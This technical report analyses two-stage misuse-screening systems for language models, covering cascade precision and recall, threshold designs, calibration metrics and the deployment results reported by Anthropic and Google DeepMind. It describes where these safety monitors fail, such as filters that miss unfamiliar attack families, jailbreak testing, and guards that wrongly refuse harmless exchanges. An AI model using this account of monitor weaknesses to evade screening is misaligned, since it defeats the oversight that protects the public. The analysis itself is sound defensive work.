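The second stage raises precision from 1 in 580 to about 1 in 5.6, and the two stages together catch 90% of misuse. If the system refuses every exchange that the second stage flags, it turns away 410 harmless ones a day, or 0.04% of harmless exchanges. The provider could also have people read the flagged exchanges first. At one minute each, 500 of them would take one person a little over eight hours, or about a working day. Reading everything the first stage flags would take 115 people the same time.

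More than four in five of the final flags are still wrong, even though both classifiers are good and the second clears over 99% of the harmless exchanges it receives. This happens because misuse is so rare in this traffic.

The same result follows from the odds. A first-stage flag multiplies the odds of misuse by about 17. The second stage flags 94.7% of the misuse and 0.75% of the harmless exchanges passed to it, so its flag multiplies the odds by a further 127. Together, the two flags raise the odds from 1:9,999 to about 1:4.6.

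Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, use this multiplication to argue for a second check on a different kind of classifier, which judges whether a simulated attack on a language model has worked. They assume a first judge that recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly reports success for 30% of failed ones. If 5% of attacks succeed, only 14% of its positive verdicts are right. A second judge, with corresponding rates of 85% and 10%, then checks those positive verdicts, and 57% of the ones it confirms are right. Both results are calculated from assumed error rates, and the 57% also assumes that the two judges make their mistakes independently.

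### When both stages make the same mistakes

The factor of 127 comes from the second stage's error rates on escalated exchanges. A provider still designing its system will more often know the second stage's error rates on ordinary traffic. Those can be misleading because the only harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are ones the first stage flagged. Both stages may well flag a virologist's question about a dangerous pathogen, for example.

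Suppose the second stage, run on all traffic by itself, would flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, or about 1,000 a day. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold of their second stage to flag that share of the WildChat conversations. How many of the 1,000 false flags remain in the two-stage system depends on how many of those exchanges the first stage also flags:

| Overlap in false alarms | Harmless exchanges flagged by both stages | Precision with 90 misuse exchanges caught |
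|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 55 | 62% |
| Partial (the running example) | 410 | 18% |
| Complete | 1,000 | 8% |

If the stages err independently, the first stage flags 5.5% of the 1,000, the same rate as for other harmless exchanges, and clears the rest. If the overlap is complete, it clears none of them, and the first stage saves money without improving precision. Noumi and colleagues likewise conclude that as their judges' errors become more alike, the second judge contributes less, until its verdict adds nothing. They recommend a second stage that differs from the first in some way that matters, such as a model from another provider or one that uses other evidence, because two prompts to the same model act as a single detector and add latency.

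Overlapping misses are less of a problem for a cascade. If each stage alone misses 5 of the 100 misuse exchanges, the cascade catches about 90 when the misses are independent and 95 when both stages miss the same 5.

Two stages can perform better than the stronger classifier alone if their errors are partly independent. In this example, the second stage alone would catch 95 misuse exchanges and raise 1,000 false alarms, a precision of 8.7%. Adding the first-stage filter removes 590 of the false alarms but misses 5 of the 95 misuse exchanges. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues often saw a similar small improvement on their test data when the first stage's threshold was low, and they give the same explanation.

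A probe seems to complement a separate classifier well in this respect, since it reads the guarded model's activations while the classifier reads the text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how a probe and two separate classifiers, all trained on the same kind of data, ranked the same set of jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking agreed less with a separate classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only jailbreak attempts, so it did not measure whether the stages raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges, which affects precision.

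### The first stage limits recall

The recall of the whole system is the product of two shares:

overall recall = first-stage recall × share of escalated misuse that the second stage flags

= 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the 5 exchanges that the first stage misses limit overall recall to 95%. In the study of high-stakes interactions, the probe caught 43% of its targets at a 1% false positive rate. A two-stage system that used this probe at the same threshold could catch at most 43% of them.

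The provider can raise the limit by lowering the first threshold, but this takes more compute. Suppose the filter would then escalate 98 of the 100 misuse exchanges and 10% of the harmless ones. Screening would use 2.6% as much compute as the guarded model, up from 1.5%, and the second stage would read about 45,000 more exchanges a day for the chance to catch three more cases of misuse. That is probably worthwhile when the misuse is help with a biological weapon, but it may not be for spam.

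Because the second stage is easier to improve by spending more on it, providers may neglect the first stage's recall. A provider that doubles the size of its second-stage classifier will see fewer false refusals and may conclude that the system is safer, even though the first stage still misses the same share of misuse.

### Three ways to choose what to escalate

#### One threshold

Anthropic's system has a single threshold for escalation. A probe scores each exchange while the model is writing its reply, and the system treats the exchange as harmless unless the score rises above the threshold. If it does, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines its score with the probe's into a final score.

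With one threshold, the first stage can classify an exchange as harmless but not as harmful, so the second stage has to process even exchanges that the first stage scores as almost certainly harmful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a simple version of this design can also do worse than the first stage alone if the threshold is too high. They suggest using the first stage to sort inputs into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and uncertain, and passing on only the uncertain ones.

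#### Two thresholds

Google DeepMind tested a design of this type for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It has a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the prompt without consulting another model.
- If the score lies in between, a Gemini model decides.

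Kramár and colleagues first tried a band centred on the probe's usual threshold. They then varied the band's upper and lower thresholds separately, since the probe may not be equally reliable at both ends.

The upper threshold reduces the second stage's work very little when misuse is rare. Suppose that 40 of the misuse exchanges in the running example score above it, along with 200 harmless ones. These 240 exchanges skip the second stage, but they are less than half a percent of the 55,090 it would otherwise check. Up to 200 harmless exchanges a day then get a final flag that no stronger classifier has checked, on top of roughly 400 false flags from the second stage. The threshold does improve recall, because at the example's error rate the second stage would have mistakenly cleared about two of the 40 misuse exchanges. An upper threshold therefore makes sense only where the probe's highest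 scores are very reliable.

#### A topic filter

OpenAI first screens exchanges by topic. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who cite system cards that OpenAI published in 2025, a classifier that needs more compute runs only if the content belongs to a high-risk subject such as biology. Recognising the subject of an exchange is easier than recognising its purpose, such as whether it comes from a student or a terrorist, so a topic filter can probably achieve high recall even for kinds of misuse that its developers did not foresee.

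The drawback is that it escalates every harmless exchange on the subject. If 4% of the traffic in the running example concerned biology, the second stage would receive 40,000 exchanges a day, fewer than the invented filter sends it. Cybersecurity is harder to separate by topic because, as Kramár and colleagues note, requests for help with cyberattacks also somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. If programming made up, say, a quarter of traffic, escalating all of it would raise the cost of screening to over 6% of the guarded model's cost. This difficulty matters more than it did in 2025, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three models it covers as high-capability in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry.

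A topic filter probably does less for precision too. When a classifier for biological weapons raises a false alarm, the exchange is usually about biology, so the topic filter will have escalated it. This is close to the case of complete overlap, in which the first stage saves compute but doesn't reduce false alarms.

| | One threshold | Two thresholds | Topic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published example | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
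| The second stage reads | everything that looks suspicious | only the doubtful cases | everything on a high-risk subject |
| The first stage can flag an exchange on its own | no | yes | no |
| Escalated share depends mainly on | the threshold | the distance between the thresholds | how popular the subject is |

### Anthropic's deployment in December 2025

The best figures from live traffic come from Anthropic, which ran its probe-based system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system classified real exchanges but did not act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges it examined. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that the system needs about one-fortieth of the compute of their single exchange classifier,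 a language model that processes every exchange in full.

They also compare it with three earlier systems. "Relative cost" in the table is the compute each system adds, as a percentage of what the oldest system adds. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative cost | Share of live traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found by testers |
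|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, small language model first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Part of the fortyfold saving comes from a newer, better optimised second-stage classifier, which accounts for a factor of three by itself. If Anthropic had run that classifier on all traffic, the relative cost would have been about 50%, so screening with the probe saves a factor of about 14. The cost formula predicts a similar factor of about 18, given a nearly free first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated. The difference could be due to rounding, or to escalated exchanges being longer than average.

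The newest system refused 0.050% of exchanges, compared with 0.038% for the single exchange classifier and 0.036% for the earlier two-stage system. That is 120 to 140 more refusals per million exchanges, which seems acceptable for a system that costs an eighth as much to run as the cheaper of the other two. The difference may not be due to the design, since the systems ran at different times.

Anthropic presents the 0.05% more favourably, as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the comparison table, the previous generation, as Anthropic implemented it for this study, has a rate of 0.073%, so the drop from that is about a third. The company's summary also describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates must be close when misuse is this rare. In the running example, which has the same overall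 flag rate, the system flags 0.050% of all exchanges and 0.041% of the harmless ones.

Neither the paper nor the summary reports how many of the flags were correct, so the deployment shows the system's compute use and its burden on users, but not its precision or its recall on real misuse. The evidence about recall comes from the hired testers and is limited. The newest system has the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but that rate is based on one success in 198,000 attempts. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could be more than five times as high, which would be worse than the measured rate of the oldest system. Anthropic also changed the rewards and some of the questions between rounds of testing. A cautious reading is that the company greatly reduced the compute needed for screening without any visible loss of protection.

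### Google DeepMind's results with about 8% passed on

Kramár and colleagues measured their two-threshold design by the same weighted error they used to compare single classifiers. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and decided the rest itself, the combination had a lower error than either model alone. The probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's compute, so this setting needs about a twelfth of the compute of sending everything to Flash. They also report a setting that uses roughly a fiftieth of Flash's compute and still has a lower error than Flash alone, which would correspond to passing on about 2% of prompts.

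Sending more prompts to the language model reduced the error only up to a certain share, after which the error rose again. This would be expected if the probe is right about some of the prompts that the language model gets wrong. Combinations with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than those with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the cost estimates left out the text that Pro generates while reasoning.

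However, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap in most settings, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent order of the methods. They also plotted the curves by measuring results on the test data at many thresholds. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter, but picking the best point on such a curve tends to overstate performance. The results support the claim that a probe and a language model together can match the language model alone at a small fraction of its cost, but they are weaker evidence that the combination is more accurate.

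These figures come from curated test sets, where attacks are far more common than on a live service. Google DeepMind has since deployed misuse-detection probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the paper doesn't report figures for that traffic comparable to Anthropic's 5.5% and 0.05%.

### Do cheap filters recognise misuse well enough?

Everything so far assumes that a cheap classifier can recognise most misuse, at least well enough to escalate it. Some evidence suggests otherwise.

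BELLS, a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, compared specialised filters with general-purpose language models in early 2025. The general models did much better, with only a short instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. Two of the specialised filters detected none of the plainly worded harmful requests in some of the most dangerous categories. Several filters also flagged harmless questions formatted like jailbreaks, apparently because they had learned to recognise the format. One conclusion is that recognising misuse takes general intelligence, which cheap specialised filters will always lack.

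A cascade partly answers this objection because it reserves a capable language model for the decisions that need one. The false alarms that BELLS found matter less here, since the second stage can correct them and few ordinary users write prompts that look like jailbreaks. But if the first-stage filter detects none of the requests in a category, the whole system's recall in that category is zero.

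BELLS tested general-purpose products, and none of them resembles the first stages that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built. Those first stages are probes that use what a large model has already computed about the text, and their developers trained them to detect one specific kind of misuse. In Google DeepMind's tests, the best probes performed nearly as well as a prompted Gemini model. The BELLS results are a good reason to measure an off-the-shelf filter's recall before using it as a first stage, but they provide little evidence about probes.

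#### Unfamiliar kinds of attack

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a study of two-stage systems that protect websites, points to a more general weakness. These systems screen for malicious requests to a web server rather than AI misuse, but they use the same arrangement, in which a fast classifier closes most requests as harmless and escalates the rest.

To test how the classifiers handle a new type of attack, the researchers withheld each of seven attack families in turn from all the data used to train the classifiers and set their thresholds. Each classifier could escalate 5% of harmless traffic, close to the 5.5% in the running example. One was a logistic regression on short sequences of characters, similar to the word-based classifiers in some misuse filters. It was tested on path traversal attacks, which try to reach files that a website is not meant to share.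 It escalated 97.3% of these requests when its training data included that family, but only 2.1% of the same requests when the family was withheld.

ModernBERT, a small neural language model, escalated 99.8% of familiar attacks but only 55.4% of unfamiliar ones. Chance differences in training made the figure for unfamiliar attacks vary from 50% to 81% over ten runs. Every run did well on familiar attacks, so ordinary testing would not have shown a provider how well its model handled unfamiliar ones.

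Kisielewicz and colleagues then used the classifiers as a first step to choose which traffic to pass to Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Jev alone escalated 99% of the path traversal attacks. When the character-based classifier passed on only the fifth of traffic that looked most suspicious, the combination escalated 19%. With ModernBERT as the first step, it escalated 79%. Jev was equally capable in each case but never received the attacks that the first step had screened out.

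The effect varied by family. When the researchers withheld the other families, the character-based classifier still escalated at least 86% of each of four, but only 68% of a fifth and 36% of a sixth. Some first stages did much better. With a public set of hand-written firewall rules, which are not trained on examples, the combination escalated at least 89% of every family. On a separate collection of recent attacks, it escalated 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. Jev's good results may be partly due to its training data, which its developer has not disclosed and which could include these well-known attack families.

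The drop to 2.1% probably overstates the danger for a probe. Path traversal attacks consist of distinctive strings of characters, and a classifier that has never seen those strings has little other evidence to use. A probe can use a large model's representation of meaning, in which requests for help with different weapons may be close together. However, Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of malicious prompts and found that they detected less than half of those in two others, so the weakness is not limited to classifiers that use character counts.

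A failure of this kind would be hard to notice in operation. If 20 of the 100 daily misuse exchanges in the running example were of a new kind, and the filter escalated 2% of those, the system's recall could be no higher than about 76%. Yet the number of escalated exchanges would fall only from 55,090 to about 55,071, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. Checking a random sample of the unflagged traffic would hardly help, because only about 1 in 39,000 of those exchanges would be misuse.

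A provider can use the researchers' method to test how well a filter catches kinds of misuse it wasn't trained on. The provider leaves one kind out of the training data, retrains the filter, and measures how much of that kind it still escalates. Because the result can depend on chance, the provider should repeat the test over several training runs. A filter that does well only on the kinds of misuse it was trained on needs a lower threshold, or a second filter of a different type beside it. Even a filter that passes the test may do worse in practice, because it may be easier to evade than the stronger classifier behind it.

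## What it means for a score to be calibrated

A filter's scores are calibrated if, among the exchanges that receive any given score, the share that are misuse equals that score. Out of 1,000 exchanges scored 0.9, about 900 would be misuse, and out of 1,000 scored 0.02, about 20. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, state the condition for a classifier f roughly like this:

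P(misuse | f(X) = s) = s, for every score s

The idea comes from weather forecasting. If a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. One dry day among them does not make the forecast wrong. Similarly, one harmless exchange with a score of 0.9 does not show that the classifier is miscalibrated, because calibration is a property of large groups of exchanges.

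### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a filter gives every exchange in the running example a score of 0.0001. Exactly 100 in 1,000,000 are misuse, so the filter is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because any threshold flags either everything or nothing.

Suppose a filter gives all 100 cases of misuse a score of 0.52 and everything else 0.51. Its ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.515 catches all the misuse with no false alarms. But its calibration is very poor, because about half of the exchanges scored 0.51 would be misuse if the scores were calibrated, and none are.

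The provider can easily calibrate the filter with the perfect ranking by replacing 0.52 with 1 and 0.51 with 0. Replacing scores can't help the filter that gives every exchange 0.0001, because misuse gets the same score as everything else.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose, for simplicity, that the hypothetical filter gives only three different scores and escalates every exchange that scores above 0.5. As in the earlier example, it escalates 55,090 exchanges, 95 of which are misuse.

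| Score | Exchanges | Misuse | Share that is misuse | Gap between score and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 944,910 | 5 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 50,000 | 20 | 0.0004 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 5,090 | 75 | 0.015 | 0.885 |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of misuse on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The points for 0.6 and 0.9 lie almost at the bottom of the diagram, so the scores are far too high.

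Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of exchanges:

ECE = 0.945 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.600 + 0.005 × 0.885 ≈ 0.035

Classifiers rarely give two exchanges exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its share of misuse. The result depends on which scores are grouped together. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide errors in opposite directions. For example, a bin might contain ten exchanges scored 0.82, all of them misuse, and ten scored 0.98, eight of them misuse. The average score and the share of misuse are both 0.9, so the bin shows no gap, although each score is off by 0.18.

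ECE can also change abruptly when the scores hardly change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) considers a predictor that gives two cases, a and b, a score of 1/2 each. If the cases are equally common, and b is always misuse while a never is, the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Raising b's score slightly and lowering a's by the same amount makes the ranking perfect, but ECE jumps from 0 to almost 0.5.

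### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins because they are averages over individual exchanges. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome, which is 1 for misuse and 0 for harmless exchanges. (Some papers use a version twice as large.) Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the error that developers minimise when they fit a logistic regression. Lower values are better for both.

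Both measures give the best average result when the filter's scores match the true probability of misuse. If 10% of a group of exchanges are misuse and the filter cannot tell them apart, a score of 0.1 for all of them gives an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A score of 0 would give 0.10, and 0.5 would give 0.25.

Unlike ECE, they also improve when a filter better separates misuse from harmless traffic. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that each measure splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same score to exchanges of different classes. The table gives all these measures for the running example, along with AUROC, which measures only ranking.

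| Filter | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter, scores as above | 0.97 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| Same filter, each score replaced by its share of misuse | 0.97 | 0 | 0.0000989 | 0.00063 |
| 0.52 for misuse, 0.51 for the rest | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 for everything | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0001000 | 0.00102 |
| 0 for everything | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001000 | infinite |

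### Why average errors mislead when misuse is rare

A filter that scores every exchange 0 catches no misuse, but a provider that chose by ECE would pick it over the invented filter. Its ECE is only 0.0001, about 350 times lower than the invented filter's.

*JUCAL* (2026) and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) point out that a classifier can reach an ECE of zero by ignoring its input and always predicting the overall class frequencies. Real models can also have a low ECE and detect harmful content poorly, even when such content is common in the test set. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as content moderators on a test set that was about half harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, the one with the lowest ECE missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other.

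Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score or log loss alongside ECE. In the running example, log loss is much more useful. The invented filter catches 95% of misuse, while the filter that gives everything 0.0001 cannot find any. Yet once the invented filter's scores are calibrated, its Brier score is only about 1% lower than the other filter's, while its log loss is 38% lower. Log loss also exposes the filter that scores everything 0, since a single case of misuse with a score of 0 makes the loss infinite. But an operator can't tell from either measure which scores are wrong.

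The errors that matter most to an operator are in the high scores, because those lead to action. In the invented filter, the average gap among escalated exchanges is 0.63. The overall figure is only 0.035 because almost 95% of the traffic has a score near zero, and that score is nearly right. Errors in a smaller group of high scores can be even easier to overlook. If a filter gave 100 exchanges a day a score of 0.9 and only one of them was misuse, those errors would add less than 0.0001 to its ECE.

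One alternative is maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. For the invented filter it is 0.885, which reveals the problem. However, *Socrates Loss* (2026) avoids this measure because it can be unstable when bins have few examples or events are rare. In a bin with only one exchange, the share of misuse is either 0 or 1, whatever the true risk.

A provider can instead check high scores directly by labelling a random sample of the exchanges that received them. A small sample is enough to reveal an error as large as the invented filter's. If a score of 0.9 were accurate, about 18 of 20 randomly chosen exchanges with that score would be misuse, so finding none or one would show that the score is wrong. Distinguishing a true share of 1.5% from one of 3% would take many hundreds of labels.

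Equal-sized bins would hide the problem. If the provider sorted the day's traffic into ten bins of 100,000 exchanges, all 55,090 escalated exchanges would fall into the top bin, along with 44,910 that scored 0.001. The bin's average score would be 0.35, and the diagram would not show what a score of 0.9 means.

### Confidence in the chosen label

Many papers on guard models measure a different kind of calibration, which compares the model's confidence in its chosen label, "harmful" or "harmless", with how often that label is correct. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as calibrated when predictions made with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. With two labels and a cut-off of 0.5, confidence is the larger of s and 1 − s, where s is the misuse score. An exchange with a misuse score of 0.02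 is therefore a "harmless" prediction with confidence 0.98.

Grouping exchanges by confidence puts those that score 0.9 and 0.1 together, since the model's confidence is 0.9 for both. Calibration errors at one score can then cancel those at the other. The invented filter gives 5,090 exchanges a score of 0.9, and 75 of them are misuse. Suppose it also gives 45,060 exchanges a score of 0.1, and all of them are harmless. It labels the first set as misuse and the second as harmless, so it is correct on 45,135 of the 50,150, which is exactly 90%. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an exchange that scores 0.9 has only a 1.5% chance of being misuse.

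When there are only two classes, calibrated misuse scores guarantee calibrated confidence, but the converse is not true. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the two definitions as equivalent in this case. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that assessing each class separately prevents errors in one class from cancelling out errors in the other.

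Papers do not always distinguish calibrated confidence from a calibrated probability of harm. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) calls a guard's "harmful probability" well calibrated based on an ECE that compares confidence with accuracy. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also computes ECE from confidence, but computes the Brier score and log loss from the probability that content is unsafe. The Brier score and log loss are the same either way, but ECE can differ greatly, so a reader has to check which version of ECE a paper reports before interpreting a high misuse score.

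### Setting a threshold

Engineers also talk about "calibrating a threshold", which usually means choosing a cut-off that flags a desired share of traffic. For example, to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, a provider could score 100,000 of them, sort the scores, and set the threshold just below the 1,000th highest. This doesn't change the scores. The filter that gives misuse 0.52 and everything else 0.51 is badly calibrated, but a provider can easily set a good threshold for it.

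This procedure does require enough different scores near the desired cut-off. Na examined a guard model that reasons in text before giving its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. A threshold has to flag either all the exchanges that share a score or none of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Even careful papers use "calibrated" ambiguously. By "calibrated thresholds", Hu means thresholds on scores that have been adjusted to be better probabilities. A provider that reports a "calibrated" filter may therefore have adjusted its scores, or may only have chosen a cutoff.

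### Which traffic, and how much harm

Scores are calibrated only for a particular population of exchanges. Suppose a filter is calibrated on a test set in which half of the exchanges are misuse. A score of 0.9 on that set means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of misuse. In the running example, the odds before screening are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. If the traffic is otherwise similar, a score of 0.9 now means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a risk of about 1 in 1,100. The filter ranks exchanges as well as before, but its scores are no longer calibrated.

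Other differences between populations also affect calibration. Liu and colleagues found that the ECE of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, ranged from 9% on one collection of prompts to 68% on another. Scores can be calibrated for a service as a whole but wrong for each part of it. For example, if equal numbers of programming and biology exchanges score 0.2, and 10% of the programming exchanges and 30% of the biology exchanges are misuse, then 0.2 is correct on average. But a reviewer who handles only biology would underestimate the risk. Lane describes a reliability diagram that plots groups separately to reveal such differences.

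A score that is an accurate probability of misuse still does not measure how severe the harm would be. A score of 0.9 means the same chance of misuse whether the suspected misuse is spam or help with a nerve agent. Reviewers need to know the suspected type of harm as well as the score, because they might reasonably open an exchange with a 5% chance of involving a nerve agent before one with a 90% chance of being spam.

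## Why misuse scores are miscalibrated, and by how much

Most misuse scores are far too high on live traffic, mainly because developers train classifiers on data that contains much more misuse than live traffic does. Developers also introduce errors when they fit and combine the scores, and some of these errors make scores too low.

### Too much misuse in the training data

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on roughly 70,000 prompts, half of which were cases of misuse. The even split gives the classifiers enough misuse to learn from. At the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000, the set would contain only about 7 cases.

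The split also determines what the scores mean. A classifier fitted with cross-entropy learns the probabilities of its training set. If the fit is good, about 90% of the training prompts that score 0.9 are misuse. In odds, the score combines the evidence in the exchange with the share of misuse in the training data:

s / (1 − s) = likelihood ratio × [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

Here s is the score and π_train is the share of misuse in the training set. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate, so a provider can divide out the training odds and multiply by the live ones:

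live odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [π_live / (1 − π_live)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

With an even split, the training odds are 1, so a score of 0.9 on the running example's traffic means odds of 9 × (0.0001 / 0.9999) = 9 / 9,999. This is the earlier example's risk of 1 in 1,100, or about 0.09%. The table applies the formula to other scores and a second base rate.

| Score, calibrated at 50% misuse | Risk if 1 exchange in 1,000 is misuse | Risk if 1 in 10,000 is misuse |
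|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 50% |

At the running example's base rate, a score of 0.999 means a 9% risk, and a score must reach about 0.99999 to mean a 90% risk. A screen that rounds to two decimal places would show both scores as 1.00.

The correction subtracts the same amount, 9.2, from the z of every exchange, so it does not change the ranking. It requires an estimate of the base rate, which providers rarely know well. As the table shows, a tenfold error in that estimate causes a nearly tenfold error in any small risk.

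Lek and colleagues trained their guard model on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. They state that its score equals the probability of harm only if safe and unsafe content are equally common, and that the true proportion of unsafe content in a real service is often unknown.

The mix of examples can also distort scores after training. Developers often standardise a probe's inputs by subtracting each activation's average over a pool of examples and dividing by its spread. When the guarded model changes, they may recompute the averages and spreads on a new pool. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) notes that a pool with a different share of harmful items shifts every score. If the new pool has a larger share of harmful items, the probe flags less harmless traffic but also less misuse.

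### When more than the base rate has changed

The formula assumes that only the base rate differs between training and live traffic. Misuse and harmless exchanges must each look the same in both.

The invented filter shows how wrong the formula can be when this assumption is false. Only 1.5% of the exchanges that the filter scores 0.9 are misuse. If it was calibrated on an evenly split training set, the formula predicts 0.09%, which is about 16 times too low. This could happen if the harmless training examples were unusually hard to tell from misuse. Developers often include harmless prompts that resemble misuse, while most real users ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. A smaller share of harmless exchanges then scores 0.9 on live traffic than in training, so misuse makes up more of the exchanges with that score than the formula predicts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expected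 a similar difference between typical traffic and one of their harmless test sets, which has many borderline prompts.

A provider can check the corrected scores without labelling anything, because accurate scores add up to the expected number of misuse cases. The hypothetical filter's corrected scores add up to about 12 a day, while a base rate of 1 in 10,000 implies 100. Something is therefore wrong, but the provider can't tell from this check whether it is the base rate, the original calibration or the assumption that the traffic is otherwise the same.

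### Training that rewards detection

Logistic regression and linear probes mostly avoid the double counting that exaggerates naive Bayes scores, but fitting can still make them overconfident. A probe with thousands of weights can often separate its training examples perfectly. Doubling every weight then reduces the training error without changing any decision. For a misuse example whose z rises from 3 to 6, the score rises from 0.953 to 0.998 and the error falls from 0.049 to 0.002. But for a harmless live exchange with a z of 3, the same doubling raises the error from 3.0 to 6.0. Developers limit the problem by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

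A developer who wants fewer misses may also give misuse examples more weight in the training loss. If each one counts k times, the best-fitting odds of misuse are k times the true odds. With k = 9, a group of exchanges that is 10% misuse gets a score of 0.5. The weighting has the same effect as adding misuse examples to the training set, and the same formula corrects it.

Anthropic's training losses distort scores in a way that is harder to undo. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* produces a probability after every token. At first, training compares each probability with the label of the whole text, which encourages calibrated estimates throughout. The loss then shifts gradually towards using only the highest probability so far. This suits a filter that stops a reply partway, since it cannot reverse that decision, and the developers found that it improved performance. Cunningham,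 Wei and colleagues later compared this loss with the one they use for their probe, and theirs gave better detection. In both cases the developers chose a loss for its detection performance, which is sensible when the filter only compares scores with a threshold, but gives no reason to expect that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the text is harmful.

#### Scores from a single word

Guard models usually get their scores by taking the probabilities they give to "safe" and "unsafe" as the next token and rescaling them to add up to 1, as Liu and colleagues describe. Lek and colleagues argue that training a model to predict one word encourages it to rely on shortcuts. They revealed test prompts to several guards a tenth at a time. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, rather than rising gradually with the evidence as they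 had expected.

The choice of answer token also affects the score. Hu asked general-purpose language models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it, then swapped the letters. On a set of moral judgements, the swap raised the false positive rate of one model, OLMo-2-7B, from 3% to 73%. Its score evidently reflected a preference for one letter as well as a judgement of the content.

Guards that reason in text before answering have a further problem, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the guard gives a score. This probably explains why 99.8% of the scores from the reasoning guard Na examined were at 0 or 1. When Na had the guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. At least one verdict in each conflicting pair must be wrong, yet almost all of the guard's scores indicate complete certainty.

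### Taking the highest of many scores

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained the weights of their moving-average probe using a plain average, but the probe's score is a maximum. Even if the average is calibrated, training does not ensure that the maximum is too.

The maximum also depends on length. Suppose that at any token of harmless text, the chance of a value above 0.9 is 1 in 10,000, and for simplicity treat the tokens as independent:

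| Length of harmless text | Chance that the highest value exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10% |
| 10,000 tokens | 63% |

If every case of misuse scores above 0.9, a score above 0.9 multiplies the odds of misuse by 100 for a short question, but only by 1.6 for a long document. Applying the same correction to all exchanges would leave scores too low for short ones and too high for long ones.

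Checking an answer repeatedly as the model writes it also increases false alarms, because each extra check is another chance for one. Na's own guard scores the answer after every sentence and stops it as soon as the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, though some of these false alarms would have occurred with a single check at the end.

### Traffic unlike the training data

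A classifier can also misscore text because it has never seen anything similar. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested this for detectors that identify jailbreaks from a model's internal activations. It set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to prompts from real users in WildChat. The false positive rate was above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

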